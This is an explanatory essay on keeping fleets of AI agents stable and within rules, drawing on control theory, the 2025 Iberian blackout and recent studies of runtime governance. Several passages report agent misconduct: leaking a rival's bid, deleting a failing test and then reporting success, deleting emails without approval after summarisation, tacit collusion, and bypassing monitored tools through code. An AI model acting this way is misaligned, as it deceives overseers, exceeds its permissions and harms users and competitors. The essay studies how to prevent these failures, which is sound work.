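*Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) proves that if all the cars in such a column are identical and use the same linear controller, errors at some frequency grow from one gap to the next, however the controller is designed. This happens because a car's engine and brakes change its position only by changing its speed, so a controller that responds less to one frequency has to respond more to another. If the error grows by 10% from gap to gap, a swing of 1 metre in the first gap becomes 6 metres in the twentieth and 107 metres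 in the fiftieth.

Seiler and co-authors found that the cars can avoid this if each also knows the lead car's position. This requires a broadcast, a modest central service that leaves each car in charge of its own driving. Purchasing agents could face a similar problem if each sees only the orders of the next firm in the supply chain.

*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović, Mitra and colleagues, 2012) analyses how random disturbances affect networks of agents. In the simplest case, each agent keeps adjusting a number towards those of its neighbours, while small random shocks disturb every number. How far a typical agent strays from the network average depends on the network's shape. If the agents form a line, the variance of this deviation grows in proportion to the number of agents. On a flat grid it grows with the logarithm of that number, and on a three-dimensional grid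 it stays bounded.

For cars in a line that sense only their position and speed relative to their neighbours, the variance grows with the cube of the number of cars, so ten times as many cars have a thousand times the variance. The whole column slowly stretches and contracts like an accordion. This motion is separate from the growth of errors from gap to gap that Seiler and co-authors studied. Local measurements can easily miss this drift. In the simplest case, every agent stays close to its neighbours while the two ends of the line move far apart.

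Agents connected in a line are also slow to agree. Du and Chan give the standard result that the speed of agreement depends on the network's algebraic connectivity. This is about 0.025 for 20 agents in a line and about 0.00025 for 200, so the larger group takes roughly a hundred times as long. Connecting every agent to every other makes agreement fast, but too high a gain can again make the system unstable. If all agents simultaneously move by a fraction k of their difference from every other agent, disagreements are multiplied by 1 − Nk, as in the stock model, so Nk must again be below 2.

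A shared reference point avoids much of this trade-off. Bamieh and co-authors showed that the variance stays bounded even in a line if each vehicle can measure its absolute position and speed as well as its distance from its neighbours. For the chain, the equivalent might be a target price that head office publishes each morning. Regional agents could still depart from it for good reason, but they would no longer have to infer the chain's position from what nearby regions are paying.

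### A language model above a reliable controller

None of these results was developed for language models, but Du and Chan offer a way to apply them when a language model only supervises a fast controller that keeps the system stable. In the warehouse, a model might set each region's stock target once a day, while an ordinary program places small orders every hour to keep stock near that target.

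Du and Chan match each weakness of the model to a fault that control engineers have long dealt with in controllers that communicate over unreliable networks. The model's response time is a delay, so its new target is based on slightly old data. A failed call is a lost message, and the previous target stays in force. Like a digital instrument, the model can output only certain values, so engineers can treat this limit as rounding. They can treat a wrong answer as a disturbance of limited size.

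The mathematics splits the model's setting θ into an ideal setting and an error:

θ = θ* + δ, with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

Under the second part, an error larger than ε has a probability of at most β(ε). (This β is unrelated to the one in the definition of input-to-state stability.) If the fast controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its setting, an error of δ disturbs the system by at most Lδ. If the fast loop is also input-to-state stable, the system should stay within a range that depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between its decisions. This is a template, not a theorem, so the assumptions have to be proved for each design.

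The assumption about errors is the hardest to meet, and Du and Chan say nobody can yet guarantee it in general. A model's probabilities can be just as high when it is wrong, so they do not reveal its error rate. Du and Chan see most promise in conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide when a planner should defer to someone else. But the method's usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones, and they found no method that gives the uniform limit the template needs.

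A model with a low average error can still make rare errors that are large enough to matter. Suppose a region's target should be 400 crates, but the model adds a zero once in 1,000 times. Twenty agents that each set one target a day set 7,300 targets a year, so about seven times a year one of them will request 4,000 crates, half the warehouse's weekly supply.

Head office can impose the limit from outside the model with a safety filter. If the filter rejects any target below 300 or above 500, the error cannot exceed 200 crates, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee may be weak, because 20 regions that all err by 200 crates in the same direction are off by 4,000 in total.

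Treating errors as outside disturbances also assumes that they don't depend on the state of the system. A model may well make worse decisions in an unfamiliar crisis than on an ordinary day. If its errors grow with the shortage, they are part of the feedback loop. A limit on errors measured in normal weeks would then not be enough to show that the loop is stable, and engineers would need something like the small-gain condition.

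There is even less evidence for groups of agents. Du and Chan describe groups of language models that already coordinate drones, vehicles and traffic signals, and report that almost none of this research proves anything about the group's stability. The exceptions have a separate safeguard. In SwarmGPT, for example, a language model proposes a drone display and an optimisation program corrects the flight paths before the drones follow them. Office agents usually have no such safeguard, so the template fits them only loosely.

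### One agent's stability budget

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) proved a theorem about an agent with much more freedom. It can adjust its own controller, switch to a different one, rearrange its tools and revise its goals while it runs. Control theory has handled most of these changes separately. Eslami and Yu asked how much an agent can change at once before the system it controls may become unstable.

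Their answer is a *stability budget*. Let γ be the rate at which errors shrink while the agent leaves everything about itself unchanged. The system is stable if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

The first two terms represent the destabilizing effects of adjusting the controller at rate ρ and the goals at rate η. The third represents the effect of a total delay τ. The last two represent the effects of switching controllers every T₁ seconds and rearranging the workflow every T₂ seconds, on average. A switch can multiply the measure of error by up to ν, and the system needs time to recover before the next one. An agent that thinks for longer adds delay, which leaves less room to switch or adapt.

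Eslami and Yu tested the budget in a small simulation in which an agent switched between two controllers. Each controller was stable alone, with errors shrinking at a rate of 0.609. In one run, the agent adapted slowly and switched every 4 seconds, with a delay of 0.03 seconds. The combined destabilizing effect was 0.392, less than the rate at which errors shrank, and the system settled. In another run, the agent adapted quickly and switched every 0.4 seconds, with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The combined effect rose to 5.271, and the system diverged.

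The two runs are too far apart to show how accurate the formula is near the limit. A separate test without delay or adaptation gives better evidence. In that case the theorem requires an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable close to that point. Eslami and Yu describe the full condition as conservative, so an agent that exceeds its budget may still be stable. Yet they call a negative balance a reliable early sign of instability, and these simulations don't support that strong a claim.

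If a purchasing agent switches between ordinary and emergency ordering whenever stock crosses 1,000 crates, a few sales either way could make it switch back and forth all day. It could instead start emergency ordering below 900 crates and stop only above 1,100. Eslami and Yu prove that a gap like this guarantees a minimum time between switches, provided the stock's rate of change is limited.

The theorem doesn't yet extend to a fleet. The terms of the budget may depend on different agents, with one adapting, another switching and a third causing the delay. Eslami and Yu point out that no single agent can then check or enforce the condition. They suggest that agents could share one budget or that a supervisor could regulate them together, but leave both ideas to future work. They also don't cover misunderstandings in language, and they acknowledge that the constants may be hard to estimate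 for a language model.

Head office also can't keep the fleet stable by giving each agent its own budget and checking the agents one by one. In the stock model, an agent with a gain of 0.15 is comfortably stable alone and removes 15% of the shortage every week, but fourteen such agents together make the shortage grow by 10% a week. Any budget for the fleet has to include the effects agents have on each other.

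### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The case is a well-documented example of many local controllers under common rules, although the controllers were generators' voltage regulators, protective switches and human operators rather than AI agents.

In March, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found no single cause, but the central problem was voltage, which depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

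In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol. They cut exports from Spain and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), brought 11 Spanish transmission lines back into service. This stopped the oscillations but moved the grid closer to overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that measures against oscillation can use up the margin that protects against overvoltage.

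Just after 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltages rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces almost immediately after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Disconnecting is a sensible way for a single plant to protect its equipment, but here it made conditions worse for all the others.

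Many of the controllers followed the rules in force. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish regulations at the time required renewable plants to operate at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 megawatts would absorb only 12 units if its output fell to 60 megawatts, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more. Plants that followed this rule on 28 April added to the rise in voltage when their output fell.

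The emergency systems also worked as designed. They automatically disconnected customers, which helps when generation is too low and the grid's frequency falls, but they were not designed for a rapid rise in voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also suggest that more heavy rotating machinery, which steadies the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

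Other units did not follow the rules. Conventional power stations were supposed to keep their reactive power at a reference level at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that some did not, though some may have been exempt. Many generating sites also had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Power Magazine reports that some plants were set to disconnect at voltages they should have withstood, and that some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

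The 75% rule did not say how quickly a power station had to respond when the voltage changed, and the panel found no economic consequence for missing the target. A station could comply and still be off target for six hours a day, while the final cascade took less than 90 seconds. Renewable plants did not have to respond to voltage changes.

The voltage limits were also poorly coordinated. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, against a usual European limit of 420, but some generators had to stay connected only up to 435. Those generators could therefore be allowed to disconnect when the grid reached its permitted maximum. Operators also manually switched the shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

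Some controllers broke the rules, so the blackout is not a pure case of well-behaved controllers failing together, and nobody can say for certain whether full compliance would have saved the grid. But the panel judged that no single factor would have caused the collapse, and some of the plants that pushed the voltage up were following the rules, so better enforcement would not have fixed that part of the problem.

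Blame is still disputed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute, stresses weaknesses in voltage control across the whole Spanish system and notes that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which predates the panel's final report. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that Spain's regulator had worked out its first fines, for minor breaches. The three cases the regulator rated very serious include one against Iberdrola and one against Redeia, the grid operator's parent company.

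The panel recommended that generators respond to the voltage itself wherever possible, that grid operators check protection settings and that shunt reactors switch automatically. Most of these changes concern how a unit must react to a disturbance, and limits on its normal behaviour do not specify that.

A rulebook for software agents can have the same gap. Suppose 20 purchasing agents share 600 orders a day equally, 30 each, and head office tells any agent to halt if its load exceeds 33, since overloaded agents make mistakes. One agent fails, and the other 19 take on 31.6 orders each. When a second fails, the load rises to 33.3 and the remaining 18 all halt, as instructed. If head office had instead told overloaded agents to take 33 orders and queue the rest, those 18 would have handled 594 orders and left six for the next day.

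## How can a central rule be enforced before an agent acts?

Suppose the retail chain collects sealed quotes, and its rule is that no supplier may learn what another has bid. The northern purchasing agent reads a quote of 11.20 a crate from one supplier, Alder. It then writes to a rival, Birch, "You would have to come in a little under 11.25." The agent's job includes reading quotes and writing to suppliers, so neither step is wrong by itself. Whether head office can stop the email depends on where it applies the rule and what information is available at that point.

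### What each kind of control can check

The simplest option is to write the rule into the agent's prompt. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that this makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot block it. Access permissions do block actions, but they usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent allowed to read quotes and send email can therefore leak a price. An output filter inspects the text of one message at a time, so it would catch "11.20" but probably miss the hint about 11.25.

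| Control | Information it uses | What it can do | The email to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | None at the moment of action | Make a violation less likely | Might still go out |
| Access permission | The agent's identity and the type of action | Block a whole type of action | Goes out, unless the agent has no email access |
| Output filter | The text of one message | Block or redact text | Probably goes out |
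| Admission check | The agent, the proposed action and, in some designs, earlier steps | Block any action that passes through it | Stopped, if the check knows the agent has read Alder's quote |
| Safety filter | The current state and a model of what the action will do | Replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one | Hard to apply to text |

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested how much prompts and output filters reduce leaks of private information. They gave pairs of agents, a coordinator and a worker, tasks that involved private records, and counted as a leak any private information that the task did not require. In one set of tasks with no attacker, leaks appeared in 48% of final answers and in 31% of the agents' internal messages and memory. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced these figures to 19% and 29%. A filter on final answers reduced leaks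 there to 1%, but the internal figure stayed at 31% because the filter never processed the internal messages.

Head office could also have a person approve each email, but staff could not keep up even with approving purchases. A reviewer with little time and a long history to read may simply click "approve". In Kaptein and colleagues' approach, another control should therefore request human approval in selected cases and attach the relevant history.

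### The smallest change that keeps the system safe

Control engineers often use a safety filter, which passes on a controller's proposed action if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible instead of blocking it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter works independently of the method that produced the proposal. It can therefore protect a system whose controller is still learning. Researchers on learning agents often call such a filter a shield.

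The filter needs a *safe set*. This is a set of states that respect the limit and from which some action can always keep respecting it. Suppose the warehouse can hold 10,000 crates. It has 8,000 on its shelves and 1,500 on the way, and an agent wants to order 1,000 more. The shelves have room for them today, but if nothing sells, the warehouse will end up with 10,500. The safe set therefore has to count the crates on the way. Let h be the room left after counting them, which is 500 here. For a proposed order u₀, the filter finds the order u that solves

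minimise (u − u₀)² subject to h′ ≥ (1 − α)h,

where h′ is the room left after the order and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With α = 1, the filter cuts the order from 1,000 crates to 500. With α = 0.5, an order may use only half of the remaining room, so the filter cuts it to 250. The lower setting keeps the warehouse further from its limit, at the price of trimming orders that would have done no harm.

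A function such as h is called a control barrier function. It is easy to write down for a warehouse but hard for a complicated machine. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) compares the options. Reachability analysis can find the largest safe set, but the computation soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Barrier functions are easier to compute but may cover only part of that set, so the filter interferes with some safe actions. Predictive filters instead plan several steps ahead each time the agent is about to act, so the computation happens then.

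With several robots, the safety of one robot's move depends on the others. Suppose two robots approaching each other are safe as long as their speeds add up to no more than 4 metres a second. A central filter could adjust both speeds together, or each robot could accept a limit of 2 and check only its own speed. The limits could also be 3 and 1 if one robot needs to go faster. With fixed limits, as with fixed spending quotas, one robot cannot use the share that the other leaves idle. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) works out conditions for avoiding collisions between robots with different abilities.

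The same choice arises with learning agents. A single shield could check every combination of their actions, but there are soon too many to check. Smaller shields for separate parts of the system are more manageable, but each must be strict enough to be safe whatever happens in the other parts.

Safety filters can also cause deadlock. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) proves that robots with barrier filters can get stuck at the edge of the safe set, where the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push of the safety condition. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor may stop and stay there, avoiding a collision but not reaching their goals. The paper also shows that the difficulty of analysing such deadlocks grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. When many robots are close together,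 their safety conditions can conflict and leave no permitted action.

The usual remedy is to make one robot yield. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023), one robot speeds up while the other slows down. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) builds yielding into the filter, which weighs the change to each robot's plan against a penalty that encodes which robot should yield.

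Purchasing agents could deadlock in a similar way. Suppose the warehouse has room for 1,000 crates, and the northern and southern agents must each send a full lorry of 600. A filter that splits the room equally allows each agent 500 crates, so neither can send a lorry. If the southern agent yields, the northern lorry can leave immediately and the southern one can follow when enough crates have sold.

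These filters suit crates, speeds and money. The nearest safe version of an email is much less clear. A program can delete a forbidden figure, but the rest of the message may still reveal it. For actions like this, a check that blocks the action and gives the agent the reason is often more practical.

### Rules about a sequence of steps

To stop the email to Birch, a check has to take account of the quote that the agent read earlier. Kaptein and colleagues build their framework around such rules, which they call policies on paths. They write each rule j as a function

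πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ),

where A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has taken, s* is the action it proposes and Σ is a shared record of facts about all the agents. The result is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same answer. An access permission is a special case that uses only A and the type of s*. A prompt is not a case at all, because it evaluates nothing.

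For sealed quotes, the rule returns 1 if s* is a message to a supplier and P shows that the agent has read a rival's quote, and 0 otherwise. When the northern agent asks to read Alder's quote, the rule returns 0 and the agent reads it. When the agent then proposes the email to Birch, the rule returns 1 and the check blocks the email. If the agent had emailed Birch before reading the quote, with the same permissions, the rule would have returned 0 for both steps.

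The shared record matters when several agents are involved. Suppose the southern agent has read Alder's sealed quote, and the northern agent asks it what price to aim for. The southern agent answers "a little under 11.25", and the northern agent emails this to Birch. The northern agent's own history contains no sealed quote, so the rule can catch the email only if Σ shows that the southern agent has seen the quote and that its answer may carry the information. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of one agent's history should be passed along with its answers to another. Their example system also updates Σ with a short delay, so, like the shared budget counter, it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

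An engine with several rules combines their scores into the probability that an action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Depending on v, the engine allows the action, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it. The formula treats the rules as independent. If 20 rules each return 0.05, v is 0.64, which could be enough to block the action even though each rule's score is low. But if all 20 respond to the same fact, the true probability might be only 0.05.

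The scores are also not yet true probabilities, because calibrating them would take many records that people have labelled as violations or not. The example system comes from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, and uses the scores as rough measures of severity. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

A simulation in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) suggests that a few hard rules may provide most of the benefit. Thirty agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, while a central language model sent some of them persuasive messages. Before each message, a selector picked from several plans, some of which were deliberately manipulative. The "unconstrained" selector had no rules. The "naive" selector rejected plans that made false or exaggerated claims, appealed to fear or were too intense. The "governed"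 selector applied the same hard rules and also scored the remaining plans.

Over five runs, the governed and naive selectors scored 0.163 and 0.167 on the study's measure of ethical cooperation and did not differ significantly on any measure. In a separate test on synthetic plans, the scoring did lead to gentler choices. The unconstrained selector scored only 0.011 on ethical cooperation, largely because that measure multiplies four factors, one of which is zero whenever a plan is misleading. Cooperation itself was about the same for all three selectors, at 26% to 28%.

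The filter took less than a microsecond per decision, but it only had to read a label on each plan that described the plan's claims as factual, exaggerated or misleading. It did not check the message that the model then wrote. There is no such label for head office's rule about sealed quotes.

Google's Sapien, by contrast, has to work with ordinary requests. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate language model first turns the user's request into a rule about which sequences of actions are permitted. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only the invoiced amount. The model that writes the rule normally reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email cannot influence it.

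Tiffany and colleagues tested a worst case in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and asked whether the rule would still permit any sequence of actions that achieves the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on short tasks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On 212 attacks in longer tasks, it ruled out 65%, compared with 32% for the list. Agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks with rules than without them. Some failed because a rule was too literal. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury". A vague request also produces a loose rule, which may permit harmful actions.

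A check that relies on history can also fail if the history is false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested rules about where a detail such as a payee came from. One planted line in the record defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack.

### How a rule loses its force

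Even a clear rule can stop working as a task moves between agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this *constraint drift*. The wording of the rule may survive in the first prompt or the final report but no longer affect the action that matters. This differs from goal drift, in which the agents' aims change. Li and colleagues describe five overlapping modes, with examples from coding:

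- In memory drift, a summary changes or omits the rule. "Do not delete anything outside the login module" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- In authority drift, a permission grows as one agent delegates to another. Permission to inspect a configuration file turns into permission to edit it.
- In information-flow drift, sensitive material passes through messages, memory or tools. An agent includes a secret key in a note to a colleague.
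- In accountability drift, the log shows what happened but not why it was allowed. Nobody can tell whether a deletion was authorised.
- In utility-induced drift, breaking the rule makes the work look more successful. An agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

Memory drift is easy to produce. When a conversation grows too long for a model, software usually replaces the older part with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in all 100 sessions. After it, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

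In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back raised this to over 90%. But an agent can still disobey a rule that stays in its context, because the rule is only a prompt. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the email agent after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Memory software can also give a stored claim more authority than it originally had. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which such software merged older notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of software and model, it kept a claim but lost the limits on how agents could use it. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

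### One coding task under Constraint State Governance

Li and colleagues propose keeping critical rules outside the agents' conversations. In their scheme, Constraint State Governance, a service stores the rules as signed records and checks every critical action against them.

Suppose a user asks a group of coding agents to fix a login bug. None of them may expose secret keys, send code outside the company, change the live configuration or delete tests. A patching agent may write only in the folder `src/auth/`, a debugging agent may run tests, and a cleanup agent may remove only temporary files.

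The service first turns each rule into a signed token. The token contains a fingerprint of the rule's wording, a test that a program can run, and the rule's scope, priority, expiry date and version. The service also signs a digest of the current state, which covers the active rules, each agent's permissions, any remaining budgets, and the labels on sensitive files.

The patching agent now proposes an edit to `src/auth/login.py`. It attaches the digest it is working from, its permission and, as evidence, the result of a failing login test. The service first runs a freshness check, comparing the agent's digest with the latest one. If the user has added a rule in the meantime, the service refuses the edit until the agent is working from the latest digest. Once the service has also confirmed that the file is within the agent's delegated scope and that the edit passes every rule's test, the edit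 goes ahead.

Next, the debugging agent tries to paste part of the program into an outside search engine. The code comes from a file labeled confidential, so the information-flow check blocks the search. Finally, the cleanup agent proposes to delete `tests/test_auth.py`. The file is not temporary, and deleting it would break the rule about tests, so the service refuses.

The service records all these decisions, including the refusals. Each record contains the decision, the reason for it, and fingerprints of the action, the permission and the evidence. Each record's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering an old record changes every later fingerprint.

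This design may be slow when many agents work at once. The digest includes the audit record's latest fingerprint, which changes with every decision. If the design is followed literally, each decision on one agent's action makes every other agent's digest out of date. Twenty agents that propose actions at the same moment would have to go one at a time and refresh their digests in between. A practical version would probably need a looser definition of a "current" digest.

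To reduce the delay, Li and colleagues propose checking only critical actions, such as deletions, outside disclosures, delegation and changes to live systems. This requires someone to decide in advance which actions are critical. Head office must also decide what happens if the checking service fails. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions where regulation requires the guarantee, but then one broken service could stop all purchasing.

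Vague and conflicting rules are harder to handle. "Be careful with this data" is too vague to become a token as written. Li and colleagues require an exact form only for rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to written policy and human judgement. Rules can also conflict, as when a privacy rule requires deleting records needed for an audit. The priority in each token determines which rule takes precedence and makes the choice visible, but a person still has to set the priorities.

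### What the guarantee depends on

Li and colleagues give a short proof that if a critical action takes place, the service must have approved it under the current rules, with valid permission, permitted information flow and recorded evidence. Once the service has published the latest fingerprint of the audit record, nobody can change an earlier entry without detection. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

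- Nobody can forge the service's signatures.
- Nobody can find two different records with the same fingerprint.
- Every critical action goes through the service.
- Each rule's test correctly identifies violations from the action's predicted effects.

Standard cryptography makes the first two reasonable. The third is much harder to ensure if agents can run code. An agent with command-line access could write a small program that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the service monitors. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as a problem for the surrounding infrastructure, which should restrict code execution or confine it to a sealed environment.

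The fourth assumption fails if the service misjudges what an action will do. For example, the command "run the tests" looks harmless, but a test script can delete files. Li and colleagues therefore say the service should treat actions with uncertain effects as unsafe, and either test them in isolation or refer them to a person. The more often it does so, the less the agents can do by themselves. The guarantee also takes the rules as given, so it doesn't protect against a bad rule from the centre.

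### Replaying 4,979 traces

Li and colleagues tested part of the scheme on 4,979 recorded traces from AgentLeak, in which two agents work on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. They used a reduced version that checks only information flow and keeps an audit record. It removed forbidden information from final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. The table shows the share of traces with a leak.

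| | Final answers | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Either internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Filter on final answers only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Checks at each transition | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

The final answers look equally safe under both defences, but the agents exposed private information internally in 68.8% of traces under one and 4.6% under the other. An auditor who read only the final answers would miss this difference.

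Li and colleagues then compared several policies on a held-out portion of the traces. The strictest policy removed all forbidden information, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and reduced forbidden exposure to 1.7%. Filtering only the final answers left forbidden exposure at 32.8%.

This was a replay of old records, so the agents could not adapt. In a live system, a worker that receives a message with gaps might rephrase its request, guess what is missing or give up. The replay also did not test delegated permissions or utility-induced drift. For each task, AgentLeak lists the private fields (typically 29) and the few that the task needs (typically 3). Most companies lack such a list, and without one a filter has to recognise private information, which is often paraphrased. When El Yagoubi and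 colleagues tried pattern matching alone on labelled examples, it found only 18% of the leaks.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also ran a small live test, in which the agents could react. In 120 scenarios, a program removed private fields from messages and memory unless the task required them. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share the data.

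## Can penalties hold agents that gain by breaking the rules?

Some violations become clear only afterwards. Suppose the northern agent expects a local festival to empty its shelves, so it claims an emergency and orders more than its weekly limit of 5,000. No admission check can tell whether the agent is right. Sales figures will show a week later whether there was a rush, but by then the supplier has delivered the order. Head office can still penalise a false claim to try to deter others. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such penalties restrained language-model agents in some settings, but had no effect or made things worse in others.

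### Prevention or punishment

Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, as when a payment tool blocks spending over the budget. A sanction, such as a fine for a false emergency, follows the action and leaves the agent able to repeat it. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, agents lose some of their autonomy under regimentation and some of their resources under sanctions.

Regimentation suits rules that a program can check before the damage is done, while sanctions suit rules whose violation shows up late or only as a pattern across many actions. Sanctions also suit rules that an agent should sometimes break. A hard limit of 5,000 would leave shelves empty in an emergency. If exceeding the limit instead carried a fine of 300, an agent that weighs costs would exceed it only when running out would cost more than 300.

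The designer can then influence agents by changing the size of the fine as well as the rule. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 15-kilometre-an-hour speed limit that keeps cars on the road for too long. The designer could leave the limit alone and cut the fine from 10,000 euros to 5, so that more cars would break the limit and finish the trip in time.

Someone also has to apply the penalties. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement by a single authority, by other agents and by the agent on itself. It divides the work into detecting an action, judging it, applying the sanction, and two steps that are easy to forget: checking whether the sanction changed later behaviour and revising the rules.

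### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be an agent's gain from a violation, p the chance that the violation leads to a penalty, and S the size of the penalty. An agent that breaks the rule can expect G − pS, and one that keeps it gains nothing. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't pay if

pS ≥ G.

If a false emergency gains the agent 1,000 and head office penalises one false claim in four, the penalty must be at least 4,000. A fine of 1,000 would leave the agent an average profit of 750 per false claim. If head office also takes back the 1,000, that counts towards the penalty, so the fine need only be 3,000.

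Better detection allows smaller penalties. The required penalty is 2,000 if head office catches half of the false claims, but 20,000 if it catches only 5%. Delayed review requires larger penalties. If the agent can make a false claim every week for four weeks before a single review with a 25% chance of catching it, it can gain 4,000, and the penalty must be 16,000.

The penalty must also be larger if head office sometimes penalises honest agents by mistake. If this happens with probability q, an honest agent loses qS per claim on average, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ G. With p at 25% and q at 5%, the penalty must rise from 4,000 to 5,000, and an honest agent loses an average of 250 per claim. If honest and dishonest agents are equally likely to be penalised, no penalty is large enough to deter dishonesty.

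Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues design their system of penalties to meet the basic condition. This approach is appealing because agents can follow a rule without approving of it. But it only works if agents respond to expected losses, and language models may not.

### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in the simulated markets where banning collusion in the agents' prompts had not reliably helped. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. Every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output meant lower prices. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms had instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see recent prices, quantities and profits and keep their own notes, but could not message each other.

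Two such firms can profit by dividing the market. One makes mostly the first product and the other mostly the second, so each comes close to a monopoly. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models often settle into this pattern without instructions to collude.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 0.82 if one has 90%. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. They compared both measures with the values expected from firms that compete independently, and converted the excess into a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Either concentration more than 80% above its competitive value or specialisation more than 150% above its own was enough for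 tier 4.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each competed against a copy of itself and each of the others, which made six configurations. Each configuration was run 15 times, for a total of 90 runs, under each of three conditions: no governance, a written prohibition and enforcement.

Enforcement relied on a *governance graph*. This is a public file, fixed before the run, that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted move between statuses and the penalty that goes with each. Two ordinary programs, neither of them a language model, put it into effect. The detector examined the market in each round for four signs of collusion:

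- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' quantities staying unusually close to each other
- high concentration
- high specialisation

When these measures crossed fixed thresholds, the detector opened a case. The controller then checked whether the graph permitted a change of status, applied the penalty and logged it. It could not invent penalties, and it did not interfere with a firm's production choices unless it suspended that firm.

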